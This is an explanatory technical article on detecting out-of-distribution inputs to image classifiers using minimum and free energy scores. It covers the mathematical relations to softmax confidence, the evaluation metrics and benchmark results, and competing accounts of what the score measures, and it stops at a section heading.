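# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by the minimum energy over labels: when it works and when it fails

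## What the minimum energy score is and how it is computed

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other source are OOD. Most tests with images use a narrower definition, in which an image is OOD if none of the model's labels applies to it, such as a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier. One common method computes a single number from an ordinary classifier, its minimum energy for the input. The detector treats a low minimum energy as a sign that the input is ID and flags inputs whose minimum energy is high.

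Classifiers need such a check because they always return one of their labels, even when none fits. A classifier of cats and dogs will label a picture of an airplane as one or the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may do so with high confidence if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the average probability of the top digit was 91%. A system warned about such inputs can switch to a cautious fallback or hand the decision to a person. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, consider this especially important for self-driving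 cars and medical diagnosis, where a confident wrong answer can do serious harm.

### From logits to energies

Given an input x, a classifier with K labels computes K raw numbers, f_1(x) to f_K(x), one for each label. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the K terms add up to 1. The largest resulting probability is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline score for OOD detection. They note that because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in the probabilities. This is partly why a network can give one label a probability near 1 even when the input is noise.

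*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes how machine learning uses the concept of energy, a term borrowed from physics. An energy-based model assigns a number, called the energy, to every combination of an input and a possible answer. The energy is low when the two fit and high when they do not. To make a prediction, the model computes the energy of each possible answer for a given input and chooses the answer with the lowest energy. The tutorial's first example is an image with six possible answers: five kinds of object, such as a truck or an animal, and "none of the above", which is not an option in a standard classifier.

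An ordinary classifier fits this scheme without any retraining. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the conditional energy of an input x and a label y as minus the logit:

E(x,y) = −f_y(x)

The label with the largest logit is now the label with the lowest energy, so every prediction stays as it was. The minimum energy is the energy of that winning label:

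E_min(x) = min_y E(x,y) = −max_y f_y(x)

The minimum energy is minus the largest logit, which is the first of three relations between the common scores. Computing it takes one pass of the input through the network, a search for the largest of K logits and a change of sign, with nothing to fit or tune. Benchmarks list the same quantity, with the sign reversed, as MaxLogit or MLS.

A conditional energy can also come from a network that takes an image and a class together and returns one energy for the pair. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) trains such a network by lowering the energy of real images and raising the energy of images that the model itself generates. A classifier is trained only on real images, and only to tell their labels apart, so its training never raises the energy of generated images.

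Liu and colleagues did not use the minimum itself as their score. They used the free energy, which draws on all the labels:

F(x) = −T log Σ_y exp(−E(x,y)/T)

Here T is a positive number, the temperature, which Liu and colleagues recommend leaving at 1. The free energy is a soft minimum because labels with low energy dominate the sum. It appears in benchmarks as the energy score or EBO, and *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes it as a widely adopted choice. With this sign convention, a low value always means that the input looks ID. Liu and colleagues often plot the negated value, so in those plots a high value means that the input looks ID.

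### How the minimum energy, the free energy and the MSP are related

The second relation bounds the distance between the two energies. The sum inside the free energy has K positive terms, and the largest of them is exp(−E_min/T). A sum of K positive terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −T, which turns the inequalities round, gives

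E_min(x) − T log K ≤ F(x) ≤ E_min(x)

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) states the same bounds in terms of the largest logit. The free energy and the minimum energy are almost equal when one logit is much larger than the others. They differ most, by T log K, when all the logits are equal. At T = 1 that maximum gap is about 2.3 for ten labels and 6.9 for a thousand, so the choice between the scores can matter more in classifiers with many labels. As T approaches zero, the free energy approaches the minimum energy.

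For the third relation, write the MSP in terms of energies. At T = 1 it is exp(−E_min) divided by the sum of all the terms exp(−E(x,y)), and that sum is by definition exp(−F). Therefore

log MSP(x) = F(x) − E_min(x)

The MSP thus depends only on the gap between the two energies, not on how high or low they are. Three inputs to a classifier with three labels illustrate the consequences.

| Logits | Minimum energy | Free energy (T = 1) | MSP |
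|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 2, 1) | −9 | −9.001 | 0.9988 |
| (4, −3, −4) | −4 | −4.001 | 0.9988 |
| (3, 3, 3) | −3 | −4.099 | 0.3333 |

Each of the second input's logits is 5 lower than the first's. The probabilities are the same, so a detector that uses the MSP cannot distinguish the two inputs. Their minimum energies differ by 5, as do their free energies. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind from a classifier of everyday objects. An ID image and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but free energies of −11.19 and −7.11. By the third relation, each image's minimum energy is within about 0.01 of its free energy.

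The minimum energy and the free energy rank the second and third inputs differently. By the minimum energy, (4, −3, −4) looks more ID than (3, 3, 3), because −4 is lower than −3. By the free energy, (3, 3, 3) looks more ID, because three logits of 3 together contribute more to the sum than a single logit of 4. This reversal requires an input on which several labels have nearly equal logits, and whether such inputs are common enough to affect detection has to be measured.

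Near-ties also explain why Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MaxLogit. A classifier with a thousand labels has many classes that look alike, and an ordinary photograph may give two of them nearly equal logits. Logits of (9, 9, 1) give an MSP of only about 0.5, so an MSP detector would probably flag the image, even though the network matches it strongly to two classes. The minimum energy is −9, the same as for the first input in the table. In their tests, MaxLogit had a negligible advantage on small images with ten classes, where its average AUROC (a measure of separation explained below) was 90.22%, compared with 90.08% for the MSP. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the AUROC was 85.8% with MaxLogit and 76.0% with the MSP.

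The shift by 5 in the table points to a difficulty, however. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, a 2025 survey of detection in networks of linked data, notes that adding one constant to all the logits of an input changes its energy but not its class probabilities. Standard training uses only these probabilities. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x) for the correct label y, which at T = 1 equals E(x,y) − F(x). If all K energies of an input rise by the same amount, both terms rise by that amount and the loss is unchanged, so the loss does not favour any particular level of energy for an input.

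Long before anyone used classifier energies for OOD detection, LeCun and colleagues concluded that an answer's energy can be used to judge its quality only by comparing it with the energies of all the other answers. A detector that compares the minimum energies of different inputs goes against this advice. LeCun and colleagues also say that detection and prediction require different training. To detect faces by energy, a system must learn to assign higher energy to images that look less like faces. For prediction, the right answer only needs to have the lowest energy.

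The score may still work even though the loss does not constrain the level of the energies. A network computes the logits of every input with the same weights, so that level may well vary with the input in some regular way. Any such regularity has to come from the network's structure and the course of its training. The dispute is over what kind of regularity it is and how far one can rely on it.

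### Setting the threshold

The detector compares the score to a threshold τ. If E_min(x) ≤ τ, it accepts the input and returns the predicted label. Otherwise, it flags the input as OOD.

This rule is the same as adding a "none of the above" label whose energy is τ for every input, and then predicting the label with the lowest energy. LeCun and colleagues describe a face detector that works this way. It gives "no face" a constant energy and predicts "face" only when the energy of "face" is below that constant. The threshold thus acts as a very crude model of everything outside the trained classes, since it treats all of it alike.

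Guarrera and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which sets τ from ID data alone because nobody can list in advance the OOD inputs a system will meet. One computes the score for ID examples that were not used to train the classifier and picks the τ that accepts a fixed share of them, typically 95%. With 1,000 such images, τ is the 950th-lowest minimum energy. About 5% of future ID inputs will then be wrongly flagged as OOD. The procedure doesn't estimate how many OOD inputs will be accepted, because it uses no OOD data.

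The 5% rate of false alarms is only an average over classes. Guarrera and colleagues reran a classifier from Liu and colleagues' experiments and found that the distribution of the largest logit differed between labels, so a single threshold gave some classes many more false alarms than others. If the mix of classes in use differs from the mix in the held-back data, the overall rate of false alarms changes too. Guarrera and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted label, using the same 95% rule. The score is computed the same way, but an energy of −8 may be ordinary for one label and suspicious for another.

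### Measuring how well a score separates the two groups

Papers often report two measures of detector performance, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ID input gets a more ID-like score than a randomly chosen OOD input. It doesn't require choosing a threshold, and it ranges from 50% for random guessing to 100% for perfect separation.

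For example, a test might have 20 ID images and 5 OOD images. Sixteen of the ID images have minimum energies of −10 or lower, and the other four have −9, −8, −7 and −4. The OOD images have −8.5, −6, −5, −3 and −2. A threshold of −7 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, which is 95%. It also accepts one of the five OOD images, the one at −8.5, so FPR95 is 20%.

The AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD image pairs in which the ID image has the lower energy. Here there are 100 pairs. The OOD image at −8.5 has higher energy than 17 of the 20 ID images, those at −6 and −5 are each higher than 19, and the last two are higher than all 20. That makes 95 pairs, so the AUROC is 95%. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still accept one in five OOD inputs at the threshold in use.

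AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when their values are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave noise images an average top probability of 91%, but it gave most real digits even higher probabilities, and the MSP separated the two groups with an AUROC of 90%.

FPR95 figures need some care because papers differ on which group counts as positive. Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark that compares OOD detectors under common rules, treats OOD inputs as positive. Its threshold must flag at least 95% of the OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that are also flagged. In the small test above, the detector would have to flag all five OOD images, and therefore everything from −8.5 upwards. That includes the ID images at −8,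 −7 and −4, so FPR95 is 15% instead of 20%. The AUROC is the same under both conventions.

Neither measure depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 1 input in 100 is OOD and the detector performs as in the example, flagging 80% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, it will flag 80 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so about six in seven alarms are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and they also report a measure that depends on the proportions.

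Results also depend on how closely the OOD inputs resemble the training classes. Researchers call inputs near-OOD when they resemble those classes closely and far-OOD when they are clearly different. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several classifiers for detection, defines near-OOD images as those that differ from the training data only in their classes (semantic shift), and far-OOD images as those that also differ in style, lighting or quality (covariate shift).

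Zhang and colleagues apply the distinction more loosely. For small images, they sort by content. Other pictures of objects are near-OOD for a classifier of objects, while digits and textures are far-OOD. ImageNet, the large collection of photographs that most recent tests use, covers so many subjects that sorting by content is hard, so for ImageNet they sorted the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on each. We therefore learn very little from the fact that detectors do better on far-OOD than on near-OOD sets for ImageNet, because the sets were labeled according to detector performance.

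Whether a blurred photograph of a dog is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on dogs depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution because a trained label applies and the classifier should recognise it. Li and colleagues ask whether a point comes from a different distribution, and blurring changes the distribution. A high energy for the photograph would therefore be an error under the first definition and correct under the second. Most published results use the first definition and leave such images out of the test.

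### The image sets that recur

MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It is an easy dataset, and good classifiers reach accuracies above 99.7% on it. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) made Fashion-MNIST from product photographs of the online shop Zalando. It has 70,000 greyscale images of clothes, shoes and bags in ten categories. Its images have the same size and file format as those in MNIST, so a classifier trained on either dataset accepts images from the other without conversion.

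CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They are small colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. It is the usual ID set for small experiments. SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, and Zhang and colleagues classify it as far-OOD for CIFAR-10. The house number in Liu and colleagues' pair of images above comes from SVHN.

Most tests use a version of ImageNet that has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Many of these categories are similar to each other, which is the situation for which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MaxLogit. iNaturalist is a collection of 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 species of plants and animals. For use against ImageNet, Huang and Li picked 110 classes of plants that ImageNet lacks and drew 10,000 images from them in *MOS* (2021). In most OOD tables, "iNaturalist" means this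 selection.

### Three views of what the score measures

Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects the probability density of the inputs, so a low value means that an input is common under the training distribution. Another view is that energy reflects the features in the network's last hidden layer, so a low value means that the input contains patterns the network learned to use for its classes. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's scores measure the wrong thing, because a network that learned only to tell its classes apart need not detect whether an input belongs to any of them.

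## The view that low energy means a common input

If we knew how common every possible input is under the training distribution, we could detect OOD inputs by flagging the rare ones. This would require the probability density p(x), which measures how much of the distribution's probability lies close to x. The density is very hard to estimate for images, because even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Liu and colleagues argue that the energy of an ordinary classifier can be used in place of a direct estimate of p(x).

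### Reading a density from the logits

In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) give the logits a second meaning. The softmax divides exp(f_y(x)) by a sum over the labels. Grathwohl and colleagues divide it by a single constant Z instead, and treat the result as the joint density of the input and the label:

p(x,y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the density add up to 1 over all inputs and labels. Summing over the labels gives the density of the input alone. At T = 1 that sum is exp(−F(x)), so

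log p(x) = −F(x) − log Z

This reading is consistent with the classifier's output, because dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax probabilities. Nobody can compute Z for a real network, since it is an integral over all possible images. But *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that log Z is the same for every input, so leaving it out doesn't affect detection.

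This view also implies that two inputs whose free energies differ by 1 have densities that differ by a factor of e, about 2.7. In Liu and colleagues' pair of images, the free energy of the ID photograph was 4.08 lower than that of the house number. If energy measures density, the photograph's density is about 59 times that of the house number.

Apart from the constant, the minimum energy is minus the log of the joint density of the input and its best label. It lies within log K of the free energy, so it can stand in for the input's density about as well as the free energy can, at least when there are few labels.

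This defines a density, but it doesn't show that the density matches that of the training data. Grathwohl and colleagues note that any function that takes an input and returns a number can serve as an energy. Even a network with random weights therefore defines a density in this sense, but that density wouldn't be useful for finding unusual photographs.

Later papers often blur the two. Liu and colleagues call energy scores "provably aligned with the density of inputs", and *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) repeats the phrase almost word for word. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) prove that the free energy is a linear function of the negative log of the "model-implied" density, but this follows directly from the definition. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*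 (2022) is more careful and says only that the energy would "ideally" match the density of the ID data. Grathwohl and colleagues added a term to the loss to produce a match, rather than relying on ordinary training.

### Does training lower the energy of training inputs?

Liu and colleagues do give a reason to expect some match from ordinary training. At T = 1, the cross-entropy loss is E(x,y) − F(x), where y is the correct label. Reducing the first term lowers the energy of the correct label, which lowers the free energy F(x), while reducing the second term, −F(x), raises F(x). Liu and colleagues argue that the first effect is stronger because the correct label dominates the sum inside the free energy. Training would then lower the free energy of the training inputs.

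We can check this by working out a single step of gradient descent, treating the logits as numbers that the step can change directly. *The Z-loss* (2016), a paper on alternative loss functions, gives the gradients: p_j for the logit of each wrong label and p_y − 1 for that of the correct label. A step of size η therefore raises the correct logit by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by ηp_j. Raising any logit f_j by a small amount lowers the free energy by p_j times that amount. Adding up the contributions of all the labels gives

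change in F ≈ η (Σ_j p_j² − p_y)

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives an input the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The sum of their squares is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. The effect of the step depends on which label is correct.

| Correct label | Change in the logits (times η) | Change in free energy (times η) | Change in minimum energy (times η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with probability 0.7 | +0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.16 | −0.3 |
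| The one with probability 0.2 | −0.7, +0.8, −0.1 | +0.34 | +0.7 |

Liu and colleagues are right about inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The sum of the squared probabilities cannot exceed the largest probability, so if the correct label has the largest probability, the step cannot raise the free energy. When the classifier is wrong, the step can raise it, as in the second row. A small step lowers the minimum energy if the top label is correct and raises it if the top label is wrong. By the end of training, most networks classify nearly all their training images correctly, so most late steps lower the energy.

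Each training step lowers the free energy less as the classifier becomes surer of its answer. At p_y = 0.99, the change is only about −0.01η. The formula also has no term for p(x), so how common an input is can affect its energy only indirectly. A common kind of image comes up in more training steps, and all those steps change the same weights. This is a reasonable explanation for a link between energy and density, but an image's energy will also depend on how easy the image is to classify, and an unusual image can be very easy to classify.

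Akhavan Attar and colleagues found this dependence in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They compared two test images with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998. The free energy was −32.49 for the image the network classified correctly and −14.08 for the one it misclassified, where the correct label ranked 27th. Over the whole test set, energies tended to be higher the further down the correct label ranked.

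Both images come from the same distribution, yet the density reading makes one of them about 100 million times as common as the other. That ratio isn't absurd, because the log density of random draws from a standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 39, and the log densities of these two images would differ by only 18. But the experiment measured difficulty, and it provides no independent evidence that the second image is rarer.

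The calculation also leaves out the OOD inputs. A training step on a photograph of a cat changes weights that the network uses for every other image, so it may lower the energy of a photograph of a house number too. For the detector to work, the energy of OOD inputs has to fall less than that of ID inputs. The loss doesn't guarantee this, so we need experiments to check it.

### Results on CIFAR-10

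Liu and colleagues trained a WideResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six OOD sets: SVHN, a set of textures, and four sets of scene photographs. They computed the MSP and the free energy from the same network, with no further training.

| OOD set | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, free energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
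| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 91.89% | 90.96% |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80% | 8.26% | 95.65% | 98.35% |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15% | 27.58% | 91.37% | 94.24% |
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Average | 51.04% | 33.01% | 90.90% | 91.88% |

FPR95 drops by a large amount on all six sets. The average AUROC rises by less than one percentage point, and it falls on Textures and SVHN. The two measures can disagree because FPR95 describes a single threshold, while AUROC summarizes all of them. On Textures, the free energy accepts fewer OOD images than the MSP when the threshold accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC is lower, so it must accept more at some stricter thresholds. Many textures therefore have energies as low as those of fairly typical CIFAR-10 photographs. This is some evidence against the density view, since close-up pictures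 of surfaces are uncommon in CIFAR-10.

The house number in Liu and colleagues' example comes from SVHN, one of the two datasets on which AUROC fell, so the example doesn't show how the scores compare across the whole dataset.

The energy score also did better than the MSP on average for networks trained on other data. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it lowered FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60% and raised AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56%. With SVHN, it lowered FPR95 from 22.52% to 13.83% and raised AUROC from 96.33% to 97.18%. The CIFAR-100 detector still accepted almost three quarters of OOD images, however, and its FPR95 on house numbers was slightly worse than with the MSP (85.82% against 84.59%).

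These results show that the free energy usually beats the MSP, so it must keep some useful information that the MSP loses, but they don't show that this information is about density. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper raised a related puzzle. Grathwohl and colleagues had trained a network so that its implied density would fit the images, and that density separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of only 67%. Liu and colleagues' plain classifier reached 91%, although the two scores use the same formula apart from a constant. If energy worked because it estimates density, we would expect the network trained to estimate density to do better.

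### The loss is compatible with any density

A more basic problem is that adding the same number c(x) to all the logits of an input x changes each of its energies by −c(x) but leaves the loss unchanged. This number can be different for every input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from this that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

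We can choose c(x) so that the classifier implies any density q(x) we like. If c(x) = F(x) + log q(x), the new free energy is −log q(x), so the implied density is exactly q(x), and the accuracy has not changed. A perfect classifier of animals can therefore imply a density on which television static is the most common input. Grathwohl and colleagues based their method on this freedom. Since classification does not use the overall level of the logits, they could use it to store a density, provided that something in training put the density there.

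*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) examines methods that correct a classifier's probabilities after training. Some of these methods take raw logits as input, so an arbitrary shift in the logits can completely determine the corrected prediction while leaving the original prediction unchanged. One of the paper's remedies is to convert the logits to a standard form first. That remedy is incompatible with the density view because it removes the level of the logits, which is where information about p(x) is supposed to be. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration*, instead add an extra output and an extra loss term that tie the class scores to p(x).

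Srinivas and Fleuret also tested what density an ordinary classifier implies. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, where it reached 78.01% accuracy, and measured how the logit of each image's class changed when they added random noise to the image. Under the density reading, this change is the log of the ratio of the noisy image's density to the original's, because Z cancels. Averaged over the dataset, the noisy images had the higher density. This is direct evidence against the view, at least for that network and for small departures from real images.

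A second test gave this view more support. Srinivas and Fleuret started from random inputs and changed the pixels step by step to raise the logit of a chosen class. None of the resulting images looked realistic, but a separately trained network assigned them to the intended class 59.47% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. They conjecture that ordinary training makes the implied density partly match that of the data, but leave open why.

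### What the network's structure does to the shift

A defender of the density view can reply that a real network cannot produce every shift c(x). The last layer computes each logit from the feature vector h(x) as f_j(x) = w_j·h(x) + b_j, where w_j is the weight vector of label j and b_j is a constant. To shift all the logits by an amount that depends on the input, the same vector u must be added to every w_j. This gives c(x) = u·h(x), a far smaller family of shifts than all functions of x. Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so discourages a common vector that does not reduce the loss.

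The gradients strengthen this reply. *The Z-loss* notes that the gradients of the logits sum to zero, as does each set of logit changes in the single-step table. Ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the vectors w_j unchanged. This sum starts out small and random, and weight decay shrinks it further. So the average logit of a network trained this way tends to be close to the same constant for every input, which means that in practice the shift is no longer free to vary between inputs.

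Unfortunately for the density view, the reply proves too much. Since log p(j|x) = f_j(x) + F(x) for every label at T = 1, averaging over the K labels gives

F(x) = (average of log p(j|x) over the labels) − (average logit of x)

This holds for any classifier. The first average depends only on the class probabilities, and the loss does not constrain the average logit. If training fixes the average logit at zero, the free energy depends only on the class probabilities. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that logits that sum to zero can be computed exactly from their softmax probabilities. In that case, the minimum energy can also be computed from those probabilities.

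So the density view has a problem whether or not the average logit can vary from input to input. If it can, the loss does not control it. If it can't, the energy contains no information beyond p(y|x), and we can't infer how common an input is from how likely each label is for it. For example, the label "dog" can be certain for a photograph of a very rare breed.

The energy can still be useful, and it differs from the MSP because the MSP is always very close to 1 for confident predictions, while the average of the log probabilities still responds to how small the other probabilities are. Liu and colleagues' pair of images fits this explanation. With ten labels and an average logit of zero, a free energy of −11.19 requires the nine logits other than the largest to average about −1.2, and the top probability can be as high as 0.99996. A free energy of −7.11 allows a top probability of at most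 about 0.997. After rounding, these are close to the reported 1.0 and 0.99. The energies can therefore differ by 4 while the top probabilities look the same, even if the energy contains no separate information about density.

Weight decay does not remove differences between labels either. *TriScore* (2026) reports that some classes get systematically larger logits on ID data even when the evidence in the image is no stronger, so the raw energy depends on both the evidence in the input and a bias towards certain classes. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

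### Far from the training data

A density has to become very small far away from the data, or it could not add up to 1. In many networks, however, the energy keeps falling far from the data, which would imply that the density rises. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the result that explains this for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. The space of inputs divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, no unit switches between these two states, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant.

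Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight ray. For an image, this means making it brighter. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to one it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, f_j(αx) = s_jα + a_j. Hein and colleagues show that the probability of the label with the largest slope s_j then approaches 1 along almost every ray, under the mild condition that no two labels have the same linear function in any region.

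How the minimum energy behaves far from the data depends on the sign of the largest slope. If any label has a positive slope, its logit grows without limit and the minimum energy tends to minus infinity, so the detector accepts the input more readily the further it is from the data. If all the slopes are negative, the minimum energy rises and the detector eventually flags the input. For example, slopes of −1, −2 and −4 give logits of about −100, −200 and −400 at α = 100. The MSP is practically 1 there, so it accepts the input, but the minimum energy is about 100, far above that of any normal input, so it correctly flags it.

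But this case requires all the logits to fall together. If the average logit is the same for every input, as weight decay encourages, the logits' slopes along a ray must sum to zero. The largest slope is then positive unless all of them are zero, so the energy falls without limit along almost every ray. A constant average logit therefore protects the density view from arbitrary shifts but worsens its problem with distant inputs.

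Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) point out in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* that if the energy tends to minus infinity in some direction, the integral that defines Z is infinite, so the energy does not define a probability density. They calculate that if the directions of a network's linear functions were random, the network would avoid this with probability (1/2)^(K·L), where K is the number of labels and L is the number of regions that extend to infinity. With ten labels, the probability is 1 in 1,024 for one such region and about one in a million for two. They expect trained classifiers to avoid the problem even less often, because training encourages large logits. Their method adds a Gaussian term to the energy so that it rises far from the data.

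Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so images are confined to a box, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to such inputs. Inside the box, the energy of a ReLU network has a lower limit, so Z is finite and the implied density exists. Other inputs, such as physical measurements, may have no such limits, so this argument applies only in some fields.

Restricting inputs to valid pixel values also doesn't guarantee that the density over those inputs is sensible. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a plain network was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, the MNIST network was still more than 95% confident in 98.7% of cases, and the CIFAR-10 network in 99.9%. These figures are for softmax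 confidence, and the clipped images might still have higher energy than real ones. But they show that limiting pixel values is not enough to keep a network from confidently assigning noise to one of its classes.

### A case in which energy is exactly the density

Under strict assumptions the density view is provably correct. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, that all the classes are equally common, and that they have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread and shape of the cloud of points. The classes then differ only in their centres μ_j. Morteza and Li choose the logits

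f_j(x) = −½ (x − μ_j)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_j)

The logit for class j is minus half the squared distance from x to the centre of that class, with distance measured in units of the spread. With these logits, −F(x) equals log p(x) plus a constant, so a detector that uses the free energy makes the same decisions as one that uses the true density.

But other logits classify just as well. When we expand the square, the term −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for every label. Dropping it shifts every logit by the same c(x), which leaves logits that are linear in x and give identical probabilities, but the free energy no longer follows the density. Morteza and Li use the example of two classes on a line, centred at 2 and −2, with variance 1. The squared-distance logits are −½(x − 2)² and −½(x + 2)², and the linear ones are 2x − 2 and −2x − 2.

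| Input | Top probability | Free energy, squared-distance logits | Free energy, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 (centre of a class) | 0.9997 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| x = 0 (between the classes) | 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| x = 10 (far from both) | 1.0 | 32.00 | −18.00 |

The true density at x = 10 is smaller than at x = 2 by a factor of about e³², and the squared-distance logits reproduce this. With the linear logits, x = 10 looks more ID than any other input in the table. Both classifiers are optimal for the two classes, so the loss alone could not distinguish them, even with unlimited training data. The last layer of an ordinary network also computes linear logits, though from the feature vector rather than the input.

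Even a score that matches the density perfectly has limits. Morteza and Li simulated Gaussian classes with OOD points scattered around the origin, at equal distance from all the class centres. FPR95 rose as they increased the number of dimensions from 100 to 1,000 while keeping the distance to the centres fixed. Each added dimension contributes random variation to the distances, which makes the fixed difference between ID and OOD points harder to detect. FPR95 also rose with the number of classes. In their set-up, an OOD point is closer to each class centre than an ID point is to the centres of other classes, so each additional class makes OOD points look slightly more like ID points.

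Morteza and Li then applied their formula to real networks by fitting the Gaussians to the feature vectors of the training images. Compared with the ordinary free energy, this reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 73.60% to 57.03% and raised AUROC from 79.56% to 82.67%, with the same six OOD sets. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 91.88% to 93.23%, but FPR95 worsened from 33.01% to 37.21%. An explicit density estimate can thus detect OOD images better than the energy of the logits, though not by every measure. But the formula estimates the density of feature vectors, so two images with the same feature vector get the same score even if one is far more common.

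## The view that low energy means familiar features

An ordinary classifier's energies depend on an image only through its feature vector h(x), the activations of the last hidden layer. The network learns these features only to tell the classes apart. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that a detector based on the largest logit works mainly because OOD images lack these familiar features, not because it detects anything new in them. On this view, if a vehicle classifier gives a picture of a zebra high energy, it does so because the picture contains no wheels, wings or windows, not because it contains stripes.

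On this view, an image's energy doesn't depend directly on how common the image is. A photograph of a very rare car can have low energy if its wheels and windows are clearly visible.

### The length and direction of the feature vector

We can rewrite the last layer's formula for a logit, with its weight vector w_k and constant b_k, in terms of lengths and an angle:

f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k = |w_k| |h(x)| cos θ_k + b_k

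Here |w_k| and |h(x)| are the lengths of the weight and feature vectors, and θ_k is the angle between them. The weights and constants are the same for every input, so the minimum energy can differ between inputs only if their feature vectors differ in length or direction. Suppose the label with the lowest energy has a weight vector of length 1.5 and a constant of zero.

| Feature vector | Length | Cosine with the winning label's weights | Minimum energy |
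|---|---|---|---|
| Long, well aligned | 6 | 0.9 | −8.1 |
| Short, well aligned | 3 | 0.9 | −4.05 |
| Long, poorly aligned | 6 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| Very long, moderately aligned | 12 | 0.6 | −10.8 |

The last input looks the most ID of the four, even though it matches its class less closely than the first two do. The detector can therefore accept an OOD image just because its activations are large.

The length of the feature vector affects the MSP much less than it affects the minimum energy. If the constants are zero, doubling the feature vector doubles every logit, so logits of (6, −3, −3) become (12, −6, −6). The minimum energy falls from −6 to −12, but the MSP only rises from 0.9998 to almost exactly 1.

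### Why known classes get long feature vectors

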